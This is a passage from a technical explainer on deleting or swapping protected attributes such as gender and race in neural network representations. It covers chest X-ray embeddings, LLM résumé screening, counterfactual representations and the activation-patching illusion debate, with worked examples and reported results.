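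|f(x) − f(x⊥)| = |w·x∥| ≤ ‖w∥‖ ‖x∥‖,

where w∥ is the projection of the weights onto V. In 768 dimensions, a weight vector with no particular relation to gender has a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any single direction, so w∥ is short. In the running example, the weights (1,2) give w∥ = (1,0), and the bound for (2,1) is 2, which is exactly the shift.

A shift changes a two-class decision only if it moves the score across zero. The point (2,1) stays positive when its score falls from 4 to 2, but (2,−0.5) changes class because its score falls from 1 to −1. Points near the boundary can therefore change class even when the shift is small.

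Amin and colleagues found that a single direction in representations of biographies, the difference between the group means, had a correlation with gender above 0.95. Deleting it changed the outcomes for men and women but barely changed overall accuracy. Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignores gender, because improvements for some people can offset errors for others.

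### Chest X-rays and projection across patients

Medical researchers use the term "orthogonalization" for a different projection. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, tried to remove age, sex and race from representations of chest X-rays. They put the representations of n patients in the rows of a matrix E, with d columns, and the protected attributes in the rows of a matrix A. The orthogonal split described so far multiplies E on the right by a d × d matrix, which mixes each patient's coordinates. Weber and colleagues multiply on the left by an n × n matrix, which mixes patients:

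E′ = (I − P_A)E,

where P_A projects onto the column space of A. This is ordinary linear regression. For each coordinate, the method predicts the patients' values from their age, sex and race, and keeps the prediction errors (the residuals).

In the running example, with the groups labelled +1 and −1, the regression predicts (1,0) for everyone in A and (−1,0) for everyone in B. The residual of (2,1) is therefore (1,1), not (0,1). The linear score falls only from 4 to 3 because the method removes just the group's average contribution. This usefully preserves variation within the groups, but one must know a patient's attributes to correct their representation. If someone recorded (2,1) as a member of B, the correction would move it in the wrong direction, to (3,1).

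Weber and colleagues also refit the regression on the test patients, so each patient's result depends on who else is in the test set. With a single patient, the regression fits perfectly and the corrected representation is all zeros. They suggest at least ten patients per protected attribute.

They tested the method on two American hospital datasets with three pretrained networks. For each diagnosis, they trained one logistic regression on the original representations and another on the corrected ones, then regressed the predicted scores on the protected attributes. With representations from Google's CXR Foundation Model on one of the datasets, MIMIC, ten more years of age raised the predicted odds of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) by 52% before correction, and being Black rather than White halved them. After correction, these influences were exactly zero, which was guaranteed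 because the correction had used the test patients' own attributes.

On the same data, the AUROC for predicting a patient's sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and the AUROC for predicting whether a patient was White fell from 0.848 to 0.501. The average AUROC for diagnoses fell only from 0.789 to 0.778. On the second dataset, the diagnostic average rose slightly for both networks tested.

AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, and the classifier's decisions changed more than its ranking did. It detected 49% of patients with pleural effusion, down from 61%, and 17% of patients with enlarged hearts, down from 35%. False alarms also became rarer, so a lower decision threshold might recover many of the missed cases. But a hospital that kept the usual threshold would miss considerably more sick patients, even though AUROC fell only slightly.

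These classifiers were new, so their performance does not show how the original ones used sex or race. The regressions on the original scores are more direct evidence, but they measure only association. An older patient may have a higher score because the image shows more disease, not because the classifier relies on age itself.

Removing an attribute's influence on a classifier's scores also doesn't remove its influence on the probabilities, because the logistic function that converts scores into probabilities is nonlinear. A follow-up on the same kind of data, *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-linearities* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2024), measured the influence of age on predictions of pleural effusion. The linear correction reduced the age coefficient from 2.24 to 0.45, which was still statistically significant. A correction that accounts for the nonlinear function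 reduced it to −0.01.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested deletion in much larger systems, language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models 111 real IT résumés with names changed to suggest a particular race and gender. When the prompts were simple, instructions to avoid bias kept the differences in interview rates small. When the prompts also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

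For models whose internal representations they could access, they computed the difference between two groups' mean representations, using a separate set of synthetic texts. They divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a unit vector u. Then, at every layer and every token, they replaced the representation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' mean values along u. They did this for race and for gender. In the running example with all points shifted right by 10, this sets the horizontal coordinate to 10, the centre of the data, while plain deletion sets it to 0.

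In their first attempts, setting the component to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Someone who had measured only the change in Gemma-3's output could have mistaken a broken model for one that relies heavily on race.

With the midpoint, differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Gemma-2 and Mistral, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

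A linear probe may still succeed after the edit, because dividing by the standard deviations can turn u away from the difference between the means. For example, if the means differ by (2,1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, u points along (1,1), and after the edit the means still differ by (0.5,−0.5). The change in hiring decisions is the evidence that the edit works.

The edit also helped to explain why, without names, the models favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black universities over those affiliated with comparable, mostly White ones. A university's name could affect a decision through its prestige or location as well as through race. But editing the race direction, which was learned from texts unrelated to these universities, greatly reduced the difference, which suggests that race was a large part of the reason. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for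 which one model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either.

Deleting information from the text is a simpler alternative when the attribute appears in one place. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a Japanese hiring experiment in which removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of a preference for women. Telling the models to ignore gender did not help in any of the five models. Deletion is limited because other parts of a résumé can also reveal the attribute, as the result for universities shows.

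### What deletion cannot show

Deleting the concept part moves everyone to a neutral point, so it does not show how the classifier would treat the same person with a different attribute value. The size of the change also does not indicate which group benefits. This matters in hiring, where the direction of bias varies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), language models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. The average absolute change after deletion could be the same in all these cases.

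Keeping the sign helps with group averages but can mislead about individuals. The classifier in the running example favours group A, yet deletion raises the score of any member of A whose horizontal coordinate is negative. If that coordinate is normally distributed, this applies to 16% of the group. For these people, belonging to A can look like a disadvantage. Finding the score they would have as members of B requires replacing the concept part with the value expected in B instead of deleting it.

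Deletion also can't separate the attribute from correlated features in the same subspace. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise that changes hiring decisions when researchers push representations along it. If a race direction overlapped with this one, deleting race would also change decisions through perceived expertise. Deleting a random direction as a control would not reveal the problem, since expertise matters more to a hiring decision. Restoring the race labels might not reveal it either, because a retrained model could use race to guess some of the lost expertise information.

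## How can the attribute value be swapped while the remainder stays fixed?

To find out how a classifier would treat a member of group A if they belonged to group B, we can keep the remainder of the representation and replace the attribute part with the one we would expect for B. Lemberger and Saillenfest call the result a counterfactual representation. Ideally, both task and attribute classifiers would respond to it as they would to the representation of a text rewritten to change the attribute. It should also preserve everything unrelated to the attribute and take little compute to produce.

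### One regression per attribute value

The construction has four steps:

1. Compute the cross-covariance Σ_XZ and take its column space as V.
2. Split every representation into x∥ and x⊥ by orthogonal projection.
3. For each attribute value z, take only the examples with that value and fit a least-squares regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥. This gives a matrix of weights W(z) and a vector of constants b(z).
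4. To set the attribute of x to z, keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with the prediction for z:

x_{Z←z} = x⊥ + W(z)x⊥ + b(z).

With two genders and BERT's 768 dimensions, V is a line, so each regression predicts a single number from a 767-dimensional remainder. With three races, V is a plane, and each of the three regressions predicts two numbers.

In the running example, the regression is 0.5·x₂ + 1 for group A and 0.5·x₂ − 1 for group B, both with the same slope as LEACE's. The point (2,1) from group A therefore becomes (−0.5,1) in group B, and its score under the classifier x₁ + 2x₂ falls from 4 to 1.5.

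Applying the regression for A to the same point gives (1.5,1). The LEACE output for this point, (0.5,1), lies halfway between the two counterfactuals. LEACE uses one regression for everyone, and because the groups are equally large and their heights have the same distribution, this regression is the average of the two group regressions.

The original point differs from its counterfactual for A because it lies half a unit to the right of the average member of A at height 1. The swap discards this deviation, which accounts for 0.5 of the 2.5 points lost. The other 2 points come from the change of group and equal the difference between the two counterfactuals' scores, 3.5 and 1.5.

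Deviations average to zero within each group, but they can still change the result for an individual. If the groups are normally distributed, swapping to B raises scores for about the leftmost 1% of group A, whereas deleting the concept part raises scores for 16%.

### The expected counterfactual

Lemberger and Saillenfest justify their construction with Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference, in which a structural causal model computes each variable from its causes and a random noise term. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we infer the noise terms from what we observed, set the variable to its new value, and recompute everything that depends on it.

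In their model, the attribute Z has no causes and takes each value equally often. The remainder is normally distributed and does not depend on Z. The concept part depends on Z, on the remainder and on noise, and the classifier's prediction depends on both parts. The attribute can therefore affect the prediction only through the concept part. For the running example, the model is

x₂ = u, x₁ = m_Z + 0.5x₂ + 0.87u_Z,

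where m_A = 1, m_B = −1, and u, u_A and u_B are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1.

If we observe (2,1) in group A, we can infer that u = 1 and u_A = 0.58, but we learn nothing about u_B. When we set Z to B, the height remains 1 and the horizontal coordinate becomes −0.5 + 0.87u_B. The counterfactual is therefore a range of points at height 1 whose average is (−0.5,1), the point the regression gives. In this sense, a counterfactual representation is the expected value of a counterfactual as Pearl defines it.

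The prediction for an average representation can differ from the average prediction. The two are equal for a linear score, but if the classifier in the example converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, the predicted probability is 82% at the average point and averages 79% over the whole range of points.

The result also depends on giving each group its own noise term. If both groups shared one term, the point would keep its deviation of half a unit and become (0,1), with a score of 2. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject this version because it would impose a geometric relationship between a representation and its counterfactual, and nothing about how people write texts justifies that relationship. But we can't tell from the data which version is right, because each text appears with only one attribute value and both versions predict the same distribution of texts.

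Other methods treat the deviation differently. *Representation Surgery* (2024), a paper on steering language models, shows that a least-squares optimal edit only has to match the group means. In the example, this edit shifts every member of A two units to the left, which preserves the deviation and again gives (0,1). *MidSteer* proposes LEACE-Switch, which reverses the sign of the cross-covariance while changing the representations as little as possible on average. It moves each point in the same direction as LEACE but twice as far, so (2,1) becomes (−1,1). The point goes from half a unit right of A's mean to half a unit left of B's.

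Any of these could be right for a real text. A deviation that comes from a biography's writing style would probably remain after the pronouns are changed, while one that comes from an unusually large number of pronouns would probably reverse direction.

### Drawing the concept part at random

Guerner and colleagues developed another kind of swap for language models. One of their concepts is whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "the kids walk" and "the kid walks". To make the verb singular, they keep the remainder h⊥ of the current text's representation and add the concept part of a representation g from some other text where the next verb is singular. They then average the model's word probabilities over many such texts:

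p(word | h⊥, do(C = c)) = Σ_g p(word | h⊥ + Pg) p(g | c).

C is the concept, c is its new value, and P is the projection onto V. The notation do(C = c), also from Pearl, means that we set the concept to c rather than observe that it has this value.

The choice of g depends on c but not on h⊥. In the running example, (2,1) gets the horizontal coordinate of a randomly chosen member of B. The new coordinate has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so the result is (−1,1) on average, with an average score of 1. Since Guerner and colleagues average the predictions rather than the representations, their method also gives the right average for a nonlinear model.

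The concept part is drawn independently of the remainder because the two can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the concept. In a made-up language where "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb reveals its number, even if the representation encodes number in a separate direction. A regression for the singular would have no examples of "walk" to learn from. With independent draws, we can combine "walk" with a singular concept part and see whether the model produces "walks".

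In Guerner and colleagues' causal model, the preceding text influences both the grammatical number of the next verb and the rest of the representation. Intervening to set the number makes it independent of the text. This requires the number to be partly random given the text and to be set before the word is chosen. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that their model differs from an ordinary language model, which computes its representation deterministically from the text.

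If the concept part and the remainder are uncorrelated within each group, both constructions give the same average representation. Otherwise, they differ most for unusual remainders. At a height of 3, members of B have an average horizontal coordinate of 0.5, but independent draws still average −1, which is 1.7 standard deviations below B's average at that height.

### Individual effects and average effects

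The table compares the four ways of moving (2,1) into group B. The original score is 4.

| New concept part | (2,1) becomes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression for B | (−0.5,1) | 1.5 |
| Shift by the difference between means | (0,1) | 2 |
| LEACE-Switch | (−1,1) | 1 |
| Random draw from B | (−1,1) on average | 1 on average |

The last two agree here by coincidence. For (1,2), for example, LEACE-Switch gives (1,2) again, while random draws give (−1,2) on average. The estimated effect of group membership on this person ranges from 2 to 3 points, depending on assumptions we can't test with the data.

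On average, however, all four methods give the same answer, because each moves the mean of group A exactly to the mean of group B. The regression does this because a least-squares fit with a constant passes through the means and the remainders have the same mean in both groups. The average change in a linear score is therefore always the difference between the groups' average scores, which can be calculated without swapping anything. In the example, members of A score 1 on average and members of B score −1, so the average change is −2.

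This is a serious limitation when the attribute is correlated with the task. Suppose an occupation classifier uses only information about what people do for a living. Women in the biographies are nurses more often than men are, so their average score for "nurse" is higher. If we swap every woman's gender, their average score falls to the men's, and the method attributes the whole difference to gender. The causal model of Lemberger and Saillenfest permits this conclusion only because it treats Z as causing every average difference between the groups.

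For a linear classifier, then, a swap adds information mainly about individuals and decisions, such as which biographies the classifier would assign to a different occupation. The choice between the four methods matters for these questions.

### When the remainder can stay fixed

Orthogonal projection gives the remainders the same mean in every group. In the causal model of Lemberger and Saillenfest, the attribute does not influence the remainder at all, so the remainders must also have the same covariance in every group. If the attribute does influence the remainder, changing only the attribute gives the wrong counterfactual.

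Suppose again that the heights in group B have variance 4 instead of 1, while the regression for B stays the same. The person at (2,1) is one standard deviation above the average height in A. The natural counterpart in B may be someone also one standard deviation above average, which now means a height of 2. The regression for B then gives (0,2), which has a score of 4, so changing the group doesn't change this person's score. Keeping the height at 1 instead gives (−0.5,1), as before, and the score drops by 2.5 points.

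Shifting by the difference between group means makes a similar assumption. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that this shift is the optimal way to turn one normal distribution into another only if their covariances are equal. To handle unequal covariances, *Representation Surgery* also offers a version called MiMiC, which matches covariances as well as means but no longer holds the remainder fixed.

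We can test the assumption by comparing the covariance of the remainders across groups. A stricter test is to train a nonlinear probe to predict the attribute from the remainder. If the causal model is right, even a nonlinear probe can't do better than chance.

The biographies probably fail this test. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations with R-LACE, a small nonlinear network could still recover it perfectly. R-LACE finds the subspace by a different method, but there is little reason to expect the cross-covariance to remove nonlinear information better. The causal model is therefore at best an approximation for these data.

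### Effects through unrelated pathways

A swapped representation may be unlike any the network computes from real text. If later layers process it, it could change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection to activation patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Activation patching runs a network on one input but replaces the component of its representation along a chosen direction with the component from another input.

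They illustrate the problem with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1,0,1), and we patch in the component along (1,1,0) from an input of 5. The hidden values become (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This makes the direction (1,1,0) appear to carry the input, even though neither of its coordinates contributes to the normal computation. The first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses this difference to change the second coordinate, which is normally dormant.

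Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. For example, the model read that Mary and John went to a store and John then gave something to someone, and it had to predict "Mary". They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. One such direction was in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier research, contributes little to this task. At least three quarters of this layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output.

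Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer made the preference slightly stronger. They concluded that patching the direction had activated a dormant pathway.

A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, passed the same test. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now usually favoured the wrong name. Patching only the part of the direction that affects the relevant later components still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and confirming the role of any direction by other means.

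*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test also rejects correct explanations. In the three-value network, everyone agrees that the third coordinate, (0,0,1), carries the signal. But part of this direction, (0,−0.4,0.8), has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0,0.4,0.2), and patching along this remainder, again from an input of 5 to an input of 1, gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion under this test.

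Wu and colleagues do not consider a direction illusory just because it partly overlaps with what later layers ignore. Representations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and there is no reason for these to match the directions that later layers read. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a shift of nearly 50% from a single component is large, because three such components would reliably change the prediction.

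The reply shows that the test is inconclusive on its own, but not that the direction in the feed-forward layer contributes to the model's normal computation. The layer could contain two signals that usually cancel out, which would explain why patching the whole layer had so little effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

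Concept subspaces computed from labels are less vulnerable to this problem than directions trained to change the output. In the three-value network, suppose the input is 5 for group A and 1 for group B. The group means differ by (4,0,4), so the concept direction doesn't include the dormant coordinate. Changing the group from B to A turns (1,0,1) into (5,0,5), which is what the network computes for an input from group A. If a linear classifier reads the representation directly, there are no later layers that could contain a hidden pathway.

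Swaps based on group means can produce unnatural representations in real networks. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common kinds of intervention, including one that moves representations along a difference between means. All three produced representations that differed measurably from natural ones.

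They give a geometric reason that applies directly to random draws. Suppose a group's representations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1,0) and the height from (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the disc. A regression would predict a horizontal coordinate of 0 at every height, so its results would stay inside the disc, but they would all lie on one vertical line and vary much less than real data. If the group formed a ring instead, many of the regression's results would land in the empty middle.

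According to Grant and colleagues, such departures are harmless if they have no effect on later layers and harmful if they activate hidden pathways. An unnatural representation may be acceptable for showing that a subspace can control a model's output, but it is more of a problem for claims about what the model would predict for a real person of another gender. Researchers therefore also compare the predictions for swapped representations with those for rewritten texts.

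## How well do swapped representations stand in for edited texts?

For some datasets, researchers have both the original texts and versions rewritten for a different attribute value. They can test a swap by giving a frozen classifier the swapped representation of an original text and the representation of its rewritten version, then comparing the two predictions. Lemberger and Saillenfest did this with BERT representations, linear classifiers and the regression swap described in the previous section.

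### Sentences about moods

The first dataset, EEEC+, extends the template sentences that Feder and colleagues used and contains 40,000 short texts. One sentence in each text is neutral filler. The other has a first name, sometimes pronouns, and an adjective that determines which of five moods the person is in. To change the gender, a program replaces "Heidi" with "Hugh" and "her" with "him". To change the race, it replaces only the name.

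The training data comes in two versions. In one, mood is uncorrelated with the attribute. In the other, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the rest are about women, or about Black Americans when the attribute is race. Mood and the attribute are always uncorrelated in the test texts.

A linear probe predicted the same gender or race from the swapped representation and the edited text in 91% to 95% of cases, so the swap changes the attribute. The table compares the mood predictions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1.

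| Attribute and training data | Same mood for edit and swap | Distance, original to edit | Distance, original to swap | Distance, edit to swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, uncorrelated | 82.7% | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.158 |
| Gender, correlated | 71.8% | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Race, uncorrelated | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Race, correlated | 73.9% | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

The 83% agreement is not strong evidence that swapped representations can stand in for edited texts, because leaving the representation unchanged would have given about the same agreement. With uncorrelated training data, swapping the gender moved the mood probabilities by only 0.013, so the classifier must have predicted the original mood almost every time.

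A tiny effect is reasonable here, because gender is unrelated to mood in these training data, so the gender direction wouldn't help the classifier. It is less clear why editing the text moved the probabilities by 0.159. The classifier may respond to traces of gender in the remainder, or simply to a different name. Distances are never negative, so random shifts add up instead of cancelling. Replacing "Heidi" with another woman's name would help separate these explanations, but Lemberger and Saillenfest don't report such a test.

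With correlated training data, the original representation was, on average, a better substitute for the edited text than the swapped one. For gender the difference was slight: the original text's predictions were 0.225 away from those for the edited text, and the swap's were 0.237 away. For race the distances were 0.192 and 0.228. The average effects of editing and swapping still look similar, at 0.225 and 0.280 for gender, because averages don't show whether the two change different texts or change the same text in different ways.

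Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of bad swaps spoils the averages. They ranked the texts by how close the swap's predictions were to the edit's, starting with the closest. For gender, the correlation between estimated and true effects on individual texts was above 0.75 in the closest 66% of texts and above 0.5 in the closest 91%. This is weak support for using swaps in practice, because the ranking requires the edited texts. Selecting texts with close predictions also favours a high correlation. Adding random noise to the concept part, as their causal model allows, did not noticeably help.

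### Restaurant reviews

In a template, a program can find every word that reveals the attribute, but real texts need human editors. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews by changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. A worker might make the lobster terrible instead of excellent and leave the rude waiter alone, or remove any mention of the lobster. With the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

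Lemberger and Saillenfest fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its representations. They compared the swap with Abraham and colleagues' simple method of finding another real review. To turn bad food into good food, for example, one picks a review with good food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

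| Aspect | Human ratings of edited reviews | Classifier, edited reviews | Classifier, swapped representations | Classifier, matched reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The classifier gives service and ambiance more weight than human raters do. An explanation of the classifier should reproduce this extra weight, so the second column of numbers is the right comparison.

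The swap ranks the four aspects correctly but overestimates the effects of three, and it overestimates the effect of service by almost half. This is probably because people who were happy with the service also tended to be happier with the food, so the swap counts some of the effect of food as an effect of service. Matching avoids most of this error by keeping the other aspects the same, and its estimates were closer for all four.

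When the change was to "not mentioned", the swap came closer to the effect of editing than matching did in six of eight cases. Lemberger and Saillenfest treated "not mentioned" as a third attribute value with its own regression. They also tried deletion, which keeps only the remainder. When service went from positive to not mentioned, editing lowered the rating by 0.42 stars, the regression by 0.37 and deletion by 1.02. Texts that don't mention the service evidently have their own typical concept part, which zero approximates poorly.

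Abraham and colleagues also measure errors for individual reviews. Each effect is a list of five changes in probability, one for each star rating, and they compare the estimated list with the true one in three ways. Cosine distance depends only on the lists' directions, the difference in size only on their lengths, and Euclidean distance on both. In a two-rating example, if the true effect is (−0.2, 0.2) and the estimate is (0.2, −0.2), the difference in size is zero, but the cosine distance is 2, the maximum. The table gives the average errors for the linear classifier.

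| Distance | Random estimate | Matched reviews | Swapped representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Difference in size | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Euclidean | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The swap estimates the size of an effect better, while matching is slightly better at estimating its direction. Neither estimates direction well, since a random estimate scores 1.00. The Euclidean errors also varied by 0.10 to 0.14 between training runs, about as much as the two methods differ. Matching was at a disadvantage because most reviews lack some aspect labels, and the classifier that filled them in was right only 68% of the time. Lemberger and Saillenfest note that Abraham and colleagues had a better classifier. In the original comparison, matching beat nearly all the published explanation methods, including several that require access to the classifier's weights.

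### Random draws instead of regressions

Guerner and colleagues tested their own swap on the same benchmark. Their swap draws the concept part at random from texts with the desired value. They used the subspaces found by INLP and LEACE, so the results show what replacing the concept part adds over just deleting it. The table gives errors for classifiers that predict all five star ratings, built on BERT and its later variant RoBERTa.

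| Method | BERT, cosine | BERT, Euclidean | RoBERTa, cosine | RoBERTa, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, deletion | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| INLP, random draws | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LEACE, deletion | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LEACE, random draws | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Best other method | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Replacing the concept part worked better than deleting it in every column, most clearly for the direction of LEACE's estimates. This makes sense because deletion produces the same representation whether the editor praised the food or stopped mentioning it. The random draws also beat the best of the other methods on direction, but not on Euclidean distance. These errors aren't directly comparable with those of Lemberger and Saillenfest, who explained a different classifier.

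The advantage was less consistent on easier versions of the task. When the classifier only had to distinguish positive from negative reviews, random draws slightly increased BERT's Euclidean error, from 0.52 to 0.55 with INLP and from 0.36 to 0.37 with LEACE.

With GPT-2, the random draws had cosine distances of 0.99, no better than chance, while the best other method scored 0.59. If an intervention has no effect on the predictions, the Euclidean distance and the difference in size both equal the size of the true effect. For GPT-2, these two errors were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.66 or 0.67. The swap therefore probably left the classifier's output nearly unchanged, which would mean that the classifier uses information about the aspects that lies outside these subspaces.

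The correct result of swapping grammatical number is easy to state, since "walk" should become "walks". When Guerner and colleagues set the number to singular or plural in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, the matching verb form was the more probable one almost as often as the correct form had been before the intervention. The same intervention failed for the gender of French adjectives in a small French version of GPT-2. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the model, which has fewer parameters than the English ones and was trained on less data.

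### Which occupations depend on gender

A program can make the edited versions of the Bias in Bios biographies by exchanging gendered words. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) exchanges "he" and "she", "himself" and "herself", and "Mr" and "Ms". De-Arteaga and colleagues used such edits to find biographies that a classifier labels correctly only after the gendered words change. Before the edit, the classifier had mistaken 14.7% of the female rappers in this group for models.

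Lemberger and Saillenfest computed a similar misclassification rate with swapped representations. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after their representations were swapped to female, it had labelled 38.5% as architects before the swap. This was the highest rate for any pair of occupations. The highest rate for women was 10.8%, for surgeons whom the classifier labelled as physicians before the swap to male and correctly after it.

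Their lists of the most affected pairs included 8 of the 10 that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by editing texts. A swap can therefore suggest where to look for gender bias without anyone editing a text. The percentages are less reliable. Among male interior designers, the classifier mistook 38.5% for architects and 5.1% for photographers. These figures match 15 and 2 out of 39 people, so the top result may rest on a few dozen biographies.

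The sizes also don't match the earlier study. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported 7.1% for male paralegals mistaken for attorneys, while Lemberger and Saillenfest reported 33.3%. The two studies used different classifiers and different denominators. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted only people whom the classifier got wrong before the edit, while Lemberger and Saillenfest's formula also includes those it got right both times. That should make their percentages smaller, so the denominator can't explain why their figure is almost five times as high.

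### Turning swapped representations back into text

Another way to check a swap is to turn the new representation into text. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) does this with an inversion model, a network trained to reconstruct a text from its representation. Saillenfest (2026) used the same approach in *MUtE* to compare several swaps with edited biographies.

His own method learns a separate invertible map for each group, which turns that group's representations into a standard normal distribution. Swapping a representation from A to B means applying A's map and then the inverse of B's. If the groups in the running example are normally distributed, the two maps differ only in the mean they subtract, so (2,1) becomes (0,1), the same result as shifting by the difference between the means. When the groups have different shapes, the method also changes the remainder.

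Saillenfest decoded the representations of 628 short biographies after each swap. The table gives the BLEU overlap between the decoded text and the edited biography. BLEU counts shared word sequences and has a maximum of 100. The table also gives the share of gendered words in the decoded text that fit the new gender. In the first row, the inversion model decodes the representation of the edited biography, so this row shows how much is lost in the inversion itself.

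| Representation decoded | Overlap (BLEU) | Gendered words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited biography | 78.7 | 98% |
| Shift by the difference between means | 61.0 | 46% |
| Matching means and covariances | 60.5 | 65% |
| MUtE | 32.9 | 85% |
| Linear regressions trained to imitate MUtE | 31.2 | 92% |

Shifting representations by the difference between means left more than half of the gendered words with the old gender. Matching the covariances too produced sentences that mixed genders, such as one that began with "He" and went on to "her BA". Saillenfest argues that these methods keep a high overlap mainly because they change too little.

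MUtE changed the gender much more often, but it lost more than half of the overlap that an edited biography keeps. In one example it correctly turned "he" into "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. An explanation based on that representation could attribute an effect of the new location to gender. The comparison does not include the regression swap of Lemberger and Saillenfest, so we don't know where it would fall in this trade-off.

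The mean-shift result suggests that linear probes can miss an incomplete swap. Matching the group means is enough to match a linear probe's average scores, but the nonlinear inversion model could evidently still recover the original gender.

### Training on swapped representations

Swapped representations can also serve as extra training data. Lemberger and Saillenfest added a gender-swapped copy of every biography, with the same occupation label, to the training set so that gender would no longer help predict the occupation.

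| Training data | Accuracy | Average gap in true-positive rate | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 7.0 points | 0.81 |
| Originals and swapped copies | 79.1% | 6.0 points | 0.69 |
| Remainders only | 79.1% | 5.9 points | 0.66 |

Training on the swapped copies barely lowered accuracy but reduced the gap by only one point, and deleting the concept part did slightly better. The highest misclassification rate for men fell much further, from 38.5% to 0.9%. But this rate measures how the classifier responds to the same swaps it was trained on, so the fall shows that training worked as intended but is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real men and women.

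In a similar experiment, Saillenfest trained neural classifiers on 50,000 biographies and a swapped copy of each. MUtE lowered the typical gender gap from 0.171 to 0.105 and accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%. Shifting by the difference between means was worse on both measures, with a gap of 0.136 and an accuracy of 73.9%. On tweets labelled by race, the shift left the gap unchanged at about 0.15, while MUtE lowered it to 0.109 with almost no loss of accuracy. Since these classifiers were nonlinear, they could still tell the groups apart after a swap that matched only the means.

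### What counts as the right answer

It isn't always fair to count a difference between a swap and an edit as an error of the swap, as we have so far. Suppose that in the running example, someone rewrites the text at (2,1) for group B and its new representation is (−1,2). The score falls from 4 to 3, with the concept part contributing −3 and the remainder +2. The regression swap gives (−0.5,1), which lowers the score by 2.5. This is close to the concept part's contribution, but the swap leaves the remainder unchanged.

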